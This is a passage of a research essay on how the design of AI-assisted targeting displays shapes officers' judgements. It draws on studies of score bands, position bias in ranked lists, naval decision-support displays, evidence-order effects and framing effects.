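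A band creates the same kind of cliff and also discards information. Suppose an officer reviewing the 40 nominations with calibrated scores from 0.60 to 0.95 approves only those with at least an 80 percent chance of a correct label. Using the scores, the officer could approve 17. If the screen instead shows "high" from 0.85, "medium" from 0.70 and "low" below that, 12 nominations are marked "high" and 16 "medium", and the medium ones are right about 78 percent of the time. An officer who approves only the high band misses five nominations that met the standard, and one who also approves the medium band approves 11 that did not. A percentage avoids this, provided that it is calibrated and the officer knows what it measures. Where the software's scores are too rough to separate 0.78 from 0.82, a band represents their precision more accurately.

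Labels can also affect which software people use to examine a case, because people can see the label before opening it. When a nationwide mammography screening programme introduced AI, the worklist showed the software's prediction of normal or not normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports that some radiologists read the "normal" cases in the AI-supported viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because that made later joint reviews easier.

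### Judging first and seeing the score afterwards

If a score biases the search for evidence, one remedy is to hide it until the officer has recorded a judgement. This reduced the software's influence in Fogliato's experiment. The radiologists who judged first reported 65 percent of the flagged findings, against 71 percent for those who saw the flags from the start. The order made little difference for findings that needed urgent care (65 against 67 percent), although the radiologists knew that no dog's treatment depended on their answers.

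Radiologists who judged each image before seeing the software's answers changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5 percent of those that disagreed with the software. On findings where experts usually agree, they were more accurate than those who did not judge first when the software was wrong (66 against 62 percent) and less accurate when it was right (94 against 96 percent). Overall accuracy was 90 percent for those who judged first, 91 percent for the others, and 94 percent for the software alone. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but those who judged first found the software useful on 17 percent of images, compared with 36 percent in the other group.

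Confidence in the first answer may explain some of this. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 trials in which 27 people answered a reasoning puzzle and then saw a different answer from an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching by about 42 percent, after controlling for which answer was right. Having officers judge first therefore offers little protection against their own confident mistakes.

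Doctors in a more recent trial were more willing to revise their answers. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult a customised version of the language model GPT-4 either before or after making their own diagnosis. Those who made their own diagnosis first scored 75 percent unaided and 82 percent after seeing the AI's opinion. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They were probably more willing to revise because of the form of the advice. The model wrote a comparison of the two opinions and listed where they differed, and the physician had to revise or keep each answer, whereas Fogliato's radiologists saw only percentages and triangles.

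Even so, judging first did not beat the opposite order. Physicians who began with the AI scored 85 percent overall, which was not significantly different from the score of those who judged first, but they did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 9 points. Among physicians who followed the instructions, judging first also took about 15 percent longer, at 723 seconds per case against 631. With the same difference in speed, an officer who had time to examine 12 nominations by starting with the AI would get through 10 or 11 by judging first.

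Physicians in the trial pasted their own answers into the model along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently first, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis leaned towards the physician's answer. An officer who types a judgement into a chat-based targeting assistant and then asks for a second opinion may likewise get their own judgement back. It is safer for the software to complete and store its assessment before it receives the officer's.

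People are poor at recognising how these effects influence them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 people rate products after reading customer reviews and an AI summary, in either order. The summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in both positions. Participants said the reviews had helped them more, and they often underestimated the summary's effect. Making a judgement before seeing the AI's output may not remove its influence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms and then saw the AI's band of suspicion beside their own rating. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

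Hiding the score would have less effect in a targeting cell than in a clinic. A clinician sees a patient's X-ray whether or not software has found anything, but an officer sees a truck because the software, or an analyst using it, has already picked it out. With the 0.88 hidden, the officer still knows the truck was nominated. A stricter version would show the video without a box or label and mix in vehicles that nobody had nominated. If four of the officer's 12 examinations in a shift went to such vehicles, only eight would be left for nominations, and judging first would reduce that number further because it is slower.

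## Experiments on ranked lists, and how far they apply to target queues

Hiding the score can change how an officer judges the truck only if the officer opens its file. An officer with 40 nominations and time for 12 leaves most files unopened, and which ones get read depends largely on their row in the list. Web-search researchers have studied this kind of selection for two decades, because search companies need to know whether people click a result for its merit or its place on the page.

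### Two models of how people read a list

The *examination model* splits a choice into two steps:

chance of being chosen = chance of being looked at × chance of being accepted once seen

In this model, the chance that a person looks at an item depends only on its row, and the chance that they accept it after looking depends only on the item. Suppose people look at row 1 every time, at row 5 half the time and at row 10 one time in ten. An item that 60 percent of viewers would accept then gets chosen 60 percent of the time in row 1, 30 percent in row 5 and 6 percent in row 10.

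In the *cascade model*, people read from the top, judge each item as they come to it, and stop at the first one that is good enough. Whether they reach a row therefore depends on what stands above it:

chance of reaching row 3 = chance of rejecting row 1 × chance of rejecting row 2

If half of all readers would accept each of the top two items, 25 percent reach row 3. If only one reader in ten would accept each, 81 percent reach it. A good item can therefore lose readers because the items above it improved, which cannot happen under the examination model.

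Craswell et al. (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, changed the order of results on a major search engine and compared several explanations for how clicks changed. The cascade model did best for the top rows. Two simpler explanations did badly: that some people click row 1 whatever it contains, and that attention fades steadily down the page.

### Separating rank from merit

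Researchers cannot tell from ordinary click records how much rank matters, because a good search engine puts the best results first. They have to change the order themselves. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, had Cornell undergraduates answer ten questions with Google while a camera tracked their eyes. The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more.

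In a second round, the researchers secretly changed the order of results for some students. Some saw Google's normal order, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw the whole page reversed. Separate judges rated which summaries looked more promising. On the normal and swapped pages combined, when the top result was the better of the two, students clicked only that one on 34 pages and only the second on two. When the second result was better, they still clicked only the top one on 15 pages and only the second on nine. If students had chosen on merit alone, they should have favored the better result as strongly in second place as in first. Joachims and colleagues call the difference *trust bias*. The finding is based on 11 students, each of whom contributed several pages.

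Students who saw reversed pages partly compensated by reading more summaries and clicking lower on the page, at an average rank of 4.0 instead of 2.7. But they clicked less often, and on less relevant results. Eye tracking also showed that attention dropped sharply after row 6, about where students had to start scrolling, so the bottom of the first screen may matter more than any particular rank. Students did not follow a strict cascade either, because 57 percent of the time they had looked at the second result before clicking the first.

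On a search results page, a click can mean either opening an item or accepting it. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) separates the two using data from the travel site Expedia, where people first click on a hotel to see its page and then decide whether to book. In about a third of the 166,036 searches, Expedia had listed the hotels in random order. On those lists, a hotel in the top five rows was about six percentage points more likely to get a click than one below row 20, and a hotel in rows 6 to 10 was about three points more likely. About 7 percent of clicks led to a booking, with no detectable difference by row.

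On Expedia's normal lists, high-ranked hotels also sold better after a click. The random lists show that this happened because the algorithm had put more attractive hotels at the top, not because a high rank makes people more willing to buy. An analyst with only the normal lists could have concluded that the rank itself had this effect.

Ursu also tested why people click high rows. Expedia often placed an advertisement for an unnamed, discounted hotel in row 5, 11, 17 or 23, which pushed the hotels below it down by one row without changing their order. The hotels pushed down got fewer clicks. If shoppers had treated rank as a sign of quality, the advertisement should not have mattered, since the fifth-best hotel was still the fifth hotel on the list. Ursu concludes that lower rows lose clicks because they take more effort to reach. Joachims' students may have behaved differently because a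 search result gives a short summary, which leaves more to guess from its rank, whereas a hotel row gives the price, stars and review score.

Expedia released only searches with at least one click and over-represented those that ended in a booking. The results therefore describe how clicks were spread over the rows, but leave out visitors who looked at a random list and clicked nothing.

### Rankings that change opinions

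The order of a list can also change what people believe, if it determines which evidence they read. *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect and Its Possible Impact on the Outcomes of Elections* (2015), by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched candidates with a mock search engine. Everyone got the same search results, but some people saw those favouring one candidate first, and others saw those favouring the opponent first. Biased rankings increased the number of people choosing the favoured candidate by 20 percent or more, and many participants noticed nothing odd.

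The two researchers and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2017 and got a shift of 39 percent, close to the 37 percent they had found with a similar design. An alert that the ranking was biased cut the shift to 22 percent, and a more detailed alert cut it to 14. The shift disappeared only when the results alternated between the candidates.

An independent team got a different result. In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Draws, Tintarev and colleagues showed people with mild opinions on debated topics search results that were balanced overall, and varied how strongly the order favoured one side. Attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the order. Exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view made up most of the results they had read. If so, rank changes opinions when it keeps people from reading one side, and has much less effect on those who read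 both.

These experiments apply more to the file on one truck than to a queue of trucks. Suppose the file lists eight reports, with the five that suggest a launcher first and the three that suggest a milk tanker last. An officer who stops after four reports may weigh them perfectly well but will have seen no evidence for the tanker.

### A shopper stops after one item, and an officer may not

A shopper who wants one hotel can stop on finding it, but an officer with a target queue may approve the truck in row 9 and go on to row 10. Approving a target therefore does not end the search the way choosing an item does in the cascade model. The search ends when time or munitions run out.

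If time is the limit, the officer examines only rows 1 to 12. Row 12 has a score of 0.851 and gets a full review, while row 13 has a score of 0.842 and gets none. If the scores are calibrated, that is a difference of nine correct labels in a thousand. Attention stops abruptly instead of declining smoothly as it does in the examination model, even though the officer has no bias and has followed the list exactly as its designer intended.

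Where the cliff falls among the targets is also partly luck. If each score varies as the video changes, with a standard deviation of 0.02, a fresh run of the software would put the target in row 13 ahead of the one in row 12 nearly four times in ten. Officers cannot see this from the list, because it has to put one of the two first, however close their scores are.

If munitions are the limit, something like a cascade returns. An officer with six missiles who approves nine in ten of the nominations reviewed runs out of missiles after about seven reviews, leaving rows 8 to 12 unopened although there was time to read them. An officer who approves only half gets to about row 12. Strong nominations at the top therefore keep the officer from reading the ones below, including any that would have been a better use of the last missile.

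The hotel data suggest that rank should matter little once the officer has opened a file. This is the least secure part of the comparison, because shoppers who clicked on a hotel got pictures and reviews that were not in the list, while an officer who opens a nomination may find the same video that the software has already scored. With little new information, the officer may rely on the nomination's row in the list, as Joachims' students did. Officers are also likely to get through a smaller share of their list than shoppers do, even without fatigue, because a hotel page takes seconds to open and a proper review of a nomination takes minutes.

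An unopened hotel has no further effect on the shopper, whereas under approval by exception the strike on an unopened nomination goes ahead.

### Military displays that sort, dim and highlight

The nearest direct evidence comes from naval air defence, where crews decide which of many aircraft or ships to deal with first. The U.S. Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS, after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The programme's prototype display included a Track Priority List, in which a *track* is a radar contact the ship is following. Each line gave the track's number, up to three guesses at its intent (such as attack or reconnaissance), the next action (such as "engage"), and how long the crew could wait before taking it.

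Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, showed draft interfaces to 16 officers with an average of 18 years' service. They disagreed about how to rank tracks. One wanted to sort by the last opportunity to engage, as the Navy's Aegis system already did. Two wanted to combine that with the track's identity and the time until it could fire. Another thought automatic ranking was unrealistic because crews usually do not know the range of a track's weapons, and software tends to make pessimistic assumptions when that information is missing. One officer distrusted tables altogether and said that "people that look at alphanumerics are dangerous to their own guys".

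Another officer thought the ordering rule unimportant because the list had room for every track that mattered. The examination model supports this view for a short list, since rank cannot affect which tracks officers see if they read every line. The view does not hold when the list has 40 nominations and officers have time to review only 12.

The officers also expected to use the list in different ways. Some would start by picking a track from it and checking whether the system's priority and suggested response were right. Others would start with the windows that analysed a track's behaviour, and a few hardly wanted to use the system. The order of the list would steer the first group far more than the others.

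In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (1996), Morrison, Kelly and colleagues tested the prototype with eight expert teams in simulated peacekeeping missions full of ambiguous tracks. Each team ran two scenarios with it and two without. With the prototype, teams identified more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not late, perhaps because the dangerous tracks were obvious by then. They also took more of the required defensive actions in time. Teams used all the display's modules together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the priority list. Afterwards, the officers asked for a longer list and the ability to override its priorities.

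*Air Threat Assessment*, by Liebhaber and Feher, reports that users also found the algorithm that ranked the tracks too simple. The Navy's researchers built a new one from studies of how experienced crews judge threat, and its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced crew members. That correlation measures agreement with experts, not whether the ratings were right about the aircraft. Air-defence officers told the researchers that numerical threat ratings implied a precision that did not exist, and they preferred "high", "medium" and "low". Officers with that view would probably dismiss the gap between 0.851 and 0.842, but replacing the numbers with words would not remove the sharp drop between rows 12 and 13.

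Dimming what seems unimportant is a gentler way to direct attention. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005), 27 experienced Navy users defended a ship in a crowded simulated airspace while an algorithm dimmed the symbols of less threatening aircraft. Responses to threatening aircraft were 25 percent timelier than on a plain display, with the largest gains for threats near the edge of the screen. Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft the users judged threatening. The users did not fully trust the algorithm and spot-checked the aircraft it had dimmed. The team's 2004 conference paper reports that dimming also increased attention to threats.

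This resembles Ursu's result, because the display changed where people looked but not what they decided. It probably helped that the dimmed aircraft were still on the screen and that users had time to check some of them. The 25 percent is an average, so it could conceal a slow response to a dangerous aircraft that the algorithm had wrongly dimmed. In *Visual Search and Decluttering in Tactical Situation Displays*, 15 Air Force pilots were faster and more accurate on less cluttered displays, whether the software dimmed, shrank or removed symbols or turned them into dots. Removal is the most drastic of these methods, because pilots cannot spot-check a removed symbol.

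Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, tested the opposite approach of highlighting a single suspect. They recruited participants online and had usable data from 126. Each participant steered a ship among six others and had to work out which one was hunting or shadowing them. After a few moves, an algorithm turned the most likely ship yellow. People were right about half the time without the highlight and 75 percent of the time with it, but the algorithm alone was right 87 percent of the time. When it highlighted the wrong ship, people chose that ship 71 percent of the time.

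The highlight does not account for all of the 71 percent, because the algorithm tends to pick the wrong ship when an innocent one happens to move suspiciously, and some people would have been misled by the same movements without the aid. The experiment had no unaided answers to those same cases for comparison. Still, the figure is far above the one in six expected from guessing. For half of the participants, the screen also explained the choice, for example by reporting that a ship had shadowed theirs for 13 of the last 15 moves. The explanation raised their trust in the aid but did not significantly change how often they followed it, whether it was right or wrong.

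So dimming barely affected verdicts, while people often followed a highlight even when it was wrong. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why. One used experienced Navy personnel and the other used members of the public, and the ship task was so hard that most people got it wrong half the time. A highlight is also a stronger cue than dimming because it marks one ship as the answer, like a list with only one entry. The cue an officer gets from a ranked queue is stronger than dimming but weaker than a highlight.

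None of these military studies randomised the order of a target queue, and there may be no published experiment that has done so. In a simple design, researchers would give officers the same 40 nominations in different random orders and record which files they opened and which of those they approved. Analysing openings and approvals separately would show whether rank affects only which files officers open, as it did with hotel shoppers, or also affects their verdicts.

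### The price of a neutral order

Shuffling the whole queue would give every nomination the same 12-in-40 chance of a review, but it would waste the information in the software's scores. The 12 highest-scored nominations should contain about 10.8 correct labels, compared with about 9.3 in 12 drawn at random. Worse, a launcher that is about to fire could land in row 35. Good ordering also had value in Ursu's work on Expedia, where sorting hotels by how well they suited the customer was worth an average of $28.69 to the customer in a simulation, a fifth of the purchase price. At least 40 percent of that gain came from reduced search effort.

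Shuffling only part of the list sacrifices fewer correctly labelled targets. The software could randomise the order among nominations whose scores barely differ, say rows 9 to 16, which run from about 0.88 to 0.82. Each of the eight would then have an even chance of getting one of the last four reviews, and the officer would lose, on average, less than a tenth of a correctly labelled target per shift. Search companies similarly swap neighbouring results at random to measure the effect of position with little harm to the quality of the results.

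Alternatively, the officer could review the top ten nominations and two drawn at random from the other 30. The officer would then find about one fewer correct target every four shifts, but every nomination would have some chance of being reviewed. After 30 shifts, the headquarters would also have 60 random checks from the part of the queue that officers otherwise never open, which it could use to find out whether the lower scores are calibrated. Companies already accept similar losses to get measurements. *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) describes a randomisation programme that Thumbtack, an online marketplace, ran to learn how much its own ranking influenced customers.

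Telling officers that the order may mislead them would be easy, but the voter experiments suggest it would remove only part of the effect. Alternating between opposing items removed all of the effect in those experiments. It suits the reports on one truck better than a queue of trucks, because reports can be for or against the truck being a launcher. If the reports alternated, an officer who stopped after four of the eight would have read two for and two against.

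Showing all 40 nominations on a map instead of in a list would remove their ranking, but their position could still affect which ones the officer notices first. In the Navy experiment, dimming helped most with threats towards the edge of the screen, which suggests that users of the plain display had been slow to notice them. Nominations near the centre of a map may therefore get the attention that row 1 gets in a list.

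## Simulator and survey experiments on the order, labels and wording of target information

The order of a queue affects which files an officer opens. The order of the reports within a file may also affect the officer's verdict on the target, even if the officer reads them all. Military researchers have tested this second effect on air-defence officers in simulators. Others have tested wording and labels on intelligence agents, cadets and members of the public, mostly with written scenarios.

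### How the last report can win

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the best-known account of order effects, the *belief-adjustment model*, in 1992. A person's current belief acts as an anchor, and each new report moves it:

new belief = old belief + weight × strength of the report

Belief runs from 0 to 1, and strength from −1 (strong evidence against) to +1 (strong evidence for). The weight is how far the belief can still move, which is 1 minus the old belief for a supporting report and the old belief itself for a contrary one. The full model also multiplies each weight by a constant for how sensitive the person is to that kind of evidence, which the examples here set to 1. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, explains that the same contrary report therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one.

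Suppose an officer thinks there is a 50 percent chance the truck is a launcher, then reads one report for it and one against, each with a strength of 0.4. If the supporting report comes first, belief rises to 70 percent and then falls to 42. If the contrary report comes first, belief falls to 30 percent and then rises to 58. The 16-point gap is the product of the two strengths (0.4 × 0.4) and does not depend on the officer's initial belief. Psychologists call the greater influence of the latest evidence *recency*, and the greater influence of the earliest evidence *primacy*. Under Bayes' rule there would be no gap, because the officer would multiply the odds by each report's likelihood ratio, and the order of multiplication does not matter.

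The effect can grow with a longer file. The file on the truck held eight reports, five suggesting a launcher and three suggesting a milk tanker. If each has a strength of 0.3 and the officer starts at 50 percent, the model gives these beliefs:

| Order of the reports | Belief in a launcher after four reports | Belief after all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher reports first | 88% | 31% |
| Tanker reports first | 42% | 86% |

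With the launcher reports on top, an officer who stops halfway is nearly sure of a launcher, while one who finishes the file probably lets the truck go. A designer therefore cannot tell which way a lopsided order will push an officer without knowing how much of the file the officer will read. The strengths of the reports are invented, and Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to respond less to each new report as a series gets longer, which would shrink the gap between the two officers.

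The recency prediction also depends on people revising their belief after every report. If they give a single judgement at the end of a short, simple series, the model predicts primacy, because they anchor on the first item and adjust for the rest together. So people could reach a different judgement if they have to update their estimate after each report than if they give one estimate at the end.

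### Patriot officers and Navy officers

Operators of the U.S. Army's Patriot surface-to-air missile system have to decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile and whether to fire at it. Leonard Adelman and Terry Bresnick began testing the model on Patriot officers in *Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments* (1992). They worked at Fort Bliss, Texas, with the Army's Patriot simulators. Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, report that under certain conditions the officers identified aircraft differently, and took different engagement actions, when they received the same information in a different order. The change in actions matters more, because an officer's estimate can change a lot without affecting the decision to fire.

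In 1996, however, Adelman's group found primacy in another Patriot study. Early information had more influence than later information, the reverse of what the model predicts for people who update step by step. In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, a summary of a talk about the Patriot research, Adelman explains that experienced officers interpret the same fact differently depending on what they already know. They give the latest fact more weight than the earlier ones unless they can explain it away.

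Suppose an aircraft flies along a corridor reserved for friendly traffic and then leaves it. An officer who has been watching may assume that the pilot is avoiding bad weather and keep treating the aircraft as friendly. If the aircraft starts jamming the radar instead of leaving the corridor, weather cannot explain it, and the officer may stop believing the aircraft is friendly altogether. The formula handles this poorly because it gives each report a fixed strength, whereas here the strength depends on the explanation the officer has already formed.

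Adelman reports these effects both for officers working alone and for two-person teams, so a second person who receives the facts in the same order is not much of a safeguard. This is relevant to targeting cells in which the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all read the same file in the same order.

Perrin and colleagues (2001) found that the order of information changed U.S. Navy officers' judgements but gain-loss wording did not. The TADMUS researchers had already seen Navy commanders keep their first assessment of a threat throughout a scenario, regardless of new information. In an experiment with 43 U.S. Army officers, researchers trained some of them to look for hidden assumptions and resolve conflicting evidence. The training countered a tendency to cling to a hypothesis in some problems, but a tendency to abandon one too readily in others.

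The evidence that order matters in a target file is stronger than the evidence for any rule about whether the first or last items have more influence. If a headquarters relied on recency and moved the strongest contrary report to the end, its officers could still explain that report away.

### Are the experts making a mistake?

Some researchers deny that order effects in experts are errors. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, brought together researchers of *naturalistic decision making*, who study how experienced people decide under real working conditions. In their account, a fire commander or naval officer recognises a situation as a familiar type and acts on it, without listing options and computing probabilities. Lee Roy Beach and Raanan Lipshitz argue in the book that classical decision theory is the wrong standard for most human decisions. Marvin Cohen raises six challenges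 to the view that people who depart from that standard are biased, and asks how researchers identify an error and how much harm it does.

On this argument, an officer in the Patriot studies who interprets a late fact in light of earlier ones is using expertise. Jamming by an aircraft that has behaved like a friend for ten minutes may mean something different from jamming by an unknown aircraft. An officer who treated every report as an isolated number would be ignoring knowledge about how such events are related.

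The reply is strong when the reports appear in the order the events happened. An aircraft that enters the friendly corridor has behaved differently from one that leaves it, so even a perfect Bayesian could treat the two sequences differently. The reply is much weaker when the display sets the order. The eight reports on the truck might be sorted by source, score or processing time, and none of these orders indicates whether the truck is a launcher. Pattern matching may explain how two equally skilled officers reach opposite verdicts on the truck when their screens sort the file differently, but the sorting has still determined whether the truck is attacked.

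An experiment could separate the order of events from the order of display by printing the time of each event beside its report and shuffling only the sequence in which officers read the reports. Any difference in verdicts would then come from the display order. Time stamps would also be an easy improvement to a working system, since they would help officers work out the sequence of events even when the reports are badly sorted.

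### Lives saved and lives lost

The wording experiments are based on the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. One group chooses between saving 200 of 600 threatened people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving them all and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chooses between 400 certain deaths and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Both groups face the same two options, described differently, and each option saves 200 people on average. In the original experiment, 72 percent chose the certain option when they read about lives saved and 22 percent when they read about deaths, a far larger gap than in the recent version that McKenzie and colleagues report.

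Tversky and Kahneman explained this with *prospect theory*, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. The psychologist Valerie Reyna instead proposes *fuzzy-trace theory*, in which people store the exact numbers but decide mainly on the *gist*, the simplest meaning that separates the options. In the first version the gist is "save some people" against "save some or save none", which favours certainty. In the second it is "some people die" against "some die or none die", which favours the gamble.

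The two theories disagree about how experience affects this bias. In Reyna's, people rely more on gist as they learn a field, so experts should show more of the bias than beginners. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Spooky Judgments*, she tested the prediction on 36 employees of a U.S. intelligence agency who had volunteered. Most of them were special agents, and on average they had worked there for seven years. Each answered 30 problems like the one about the disease. The association's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making* reports that the agents showed larger framing effects than college students and were more confident in their choices. They were also more willing than the students to gamble with human lives when the problem described losses. College-educated adults fell between the two groups.

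The comparison included 36 agents, and it cannot show that working for the agency caused the difference, because agents also differ from students in age, selection and much else. A manipulation derived from fuzzy-trace theory made students look as biased as the agents, which supports the gist explanation. The special agents were not targeting officers, and the problems did not come from their work.

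In a larger test, reported in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) gave framing problems to 259 certified public accountants and 648 students. Both groups showed a framing effect, and the accountants' bias was no smaller on business problems than on the disease problem. Students who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a first intuition, showed a larger framing effect than other students. Skill with probabilities therefore seems to give an officer little protection against framing when reading an estimate of deaths.

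The accountant results also bear on the objection that the wording of a frame itself conveys information. Reyna and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars regard the two versions as different messages, but cite experiments in which people who interpreted them as equivalent still showed the effect. Kühberger found that the effect disappears when each option gives the numbers both saved and not saved. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, a newer replication and extension of work that DeKay and Dou published in 2024, found that the effect remains. Showing officers both "88 percent launcher" and "12 percent something else" may therefore reduce a framing effect without removing it.

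Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, argues that the reliance on gist behind this bias goes with healthier and better-adapted choices in life, because it keeps people focused on the values at stake. An officer who refuses any gamble that might kill a family is using gist, and few people would want that officer to calculate more. But the gist depends on the wording, so the value that comes to the officer's mind may be whichever one the display designer's template mentions.

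### Soldiers who are winning and soldiers who are losing

Haerem, Kuvaas and colleagues (2011) raise the question directly in *Do military decision makers behave as predicted by prospect theory?* In *Risk, decision frames, and experience*, Thomas (1982) surveyed about 300 U.S. Army officers and found them more willing to take risks in combat decisions than in financial ones. Officers could therefore seem more cautious in a test about budgets than in one about a convoy under attack, even if the wording of both tests stayed the same.

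Roblyer (2009), in *When Do Their Casualties Count?*, studied a choice closer to a targeting decision. In two experiments, U.S. military officers and defence civilians considered a planned attack on a target near civilians. Roblyer varied the target's value, the expected civilian casualties, and whether participants read that their side was winning or losing the war. Participants supported the attack more when the target was valuable and less when expected casualties were high. The state of the war made a difference in the hardest cases, where both the value and the expected harm were high. In those cases, participants whose side was losing paid less attention to civilian harm and were more likely to support the attack. Roblyer then examined attacks that Israeli officials approved during six years of the second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, and found the same pattern.

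Prospect theory predicts this, because people who are losing take more risks. Roblyer calls the variable a *prospect frame* because it sets the reference point. But "you are losing" and "you are winning" describe different situations, and an officer on the losing side may have good reason to value the target more, since another defeat could lose the war. The experiments therefore don't show a framing effect in the strict sense, which requires two descriptions of the same situation, but they do show that a background message can change how officers weigh civilian lives against military gain. If headquarters puts a banner about the day's losses on a targeting screen, the banner could have some of this influence even though it contains nothing about the target.

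### Why the wording made no difference to the Navy officers

Intelligence agents and accountants showed gain-loss framing effects, but the Navy officers did not, perhaps partly because the officers had more to consider. The agents had a few lines of text, and one phrase made up a large share of it. Navy officers in a realistic tactical problem have training, rules of engagement and the behaviour of the aircraft to consider, so a phrase about ships saved or lost may add little.

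Fuzzy-trace theory suggests another reason. It attributes the framing effect in the disease problem to the contrast between saving some people for certain and taking a gamble that may save nobody. When experimenters removed the words about the chance of saving nobody, the effect usually disappeared. Air defence seldom offers a certain option. An officer who fires may kill the passengers of an airliner, as the crew of the Vincennes did in 1988, and one who waits may lose the ship. Because both choices carry risk, the wording may not create a contrast between "some" and "none".

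The willingness to take risks that Thomas found in combat decisions could also hide an effect of wording. If most officers would choose the bolder option under either wording, a change in wording can alter few decisions. Roblyer's results are consistent with this, since the state of the war changed decisions mainly where the arguments for and against an attack were finely balanced. A scenario with a clear answer would probably show no effect of wording, even among people susceptible to it.

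The Navy officers worked in their own field while the agents answered questions about epidemics, but it is doubtful that this explains why only the officers were protected, since accountants were just as biased about business. The accountants were still reading a paragraph with two options, though, so working in a familiar field may help only when the evidence is familiar too. A null result among specialists is also compatible with a modest effect, because researchers can usually recruit only small numbers of them.

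These explanations give different predictions for a targeting screen. If rich evidence protects officers, the wording should matter least for the 12 nominations they examine in full and most for any they approve from a one-line summary. If officers are protected because no option has a certain outcome, the wording is dangerous when a menu describes one choice as safe, for example "hold fire: no civilian deaths" beside "strike: 30 percent chance of civilian deaths". The first label hides the risk that holding fire may leave a launcher free to kill civilians elsewhere.

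### A bystander without a label

Danielson, Conway and Vonasch studied what people do when the description of a person is missing. *What I don't know can hurt you* reports five studies, the first in three parts, with 2,204 online participants. In most versions, a U.S. pilot in Iraq has followed an ISIS chemical-weapons maker to a farmhouse where there is a second person. The pilot can fire a missile and kill both, or let both live.

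In the first part, conducted in 2016, 464 Americans each read one of seven descriptions of the second person. When that person was another ISIS soldier, 78 percent said the pilot should fire, compared with 24 percent when the person was an innocent farmer. Of those who read that nothing was known about the person, 59 percent favored firing. Participants also rated this unknown person as more deserving of death than a farmer who profited from the war. A repeat in 2020 found a similar pattern, and some participants who approved of killing the unknown person explained that anyone in the farmhouse was probably also ISIS.

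That belief could account for the whole result. If about 64 percent of participants assumed the unknown person was an enemy and responded as people did to the ISIS soldier, while the rest responded as people did to the farmer, approval would be 59 percent. When Danielson and colleagues asked 93 other people directly, 61 percent thought the person belonged to ISIS. So participants seem to have acted on a guess about who the person was, and uncertainty does not seem to have made them any more callous beyond that.

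It is harder to say whether it was a bad guess. Danielson and colleagues treat 50 percent as the unbiased answer when there is no information, but participants knew the person was in a house with a known weapons maker. They did not know what share of people in such houses are combatants, and without that base rate there is no correct figure to compare their estimates with. Their average estimate was 58 percent. In a later study with 203 people, only about half thought the person was an enemy, whether the war was against ISIS or fictional, although their average estimates of the likelihood were again a little above 50 percent.

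Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, instead requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt. An officer who shares the participants' guess would have to override it, and a screen that leaves the field blank does not remind the officer to do so.

Another of the studies gave 297 Americans a stated chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that the second person was in ISIS. Approval rose with the stated chance, and at 50 percent about four in ten wanted the pilot to fire. That is less than the 59 percent who approved in 2016 when the person was unidentified, so giving people an explicit figure may lower approval among those who would otherwise guess higher. The comparison is loose, because the target in this study was an ISIS leader and only about 27 people saw each figure. Thirty percent approved even when the second person was certainly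 a civilian, so no label would have dissuaded some people.

Attitudes explained much of the remaining variation in responses. Danielson and colleagues asked 579 Americans how far they accepted *total war*, the idea that a whole enemy nation is a legitimate target. Those who accepted it more were much more willing to bomb. British participants accepted it less and were less willing to bomb. Only 33 percent of them would have fired on the unidentified person, not significantly more than would have fired on the innocent farmer. Like the Americans, though, they rated the unidentified person as more deserving of death than every bystander except the soldier. A missing label may therefore affect decisions differently in different armies, and a display that proved safe in one country's tests might not be safe with an ally's officers.

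All the participants were civilians reading a story, and in every version the person they might kill was a bystander. On a targeting screen, the person whose status is in doubt may also be the target. The label would then affect the decision both as evidence that the attack is lawful and in the estimate of harm to civilians, which excludes anyone recorded as a combatant.

### AI labels on a battlefield video

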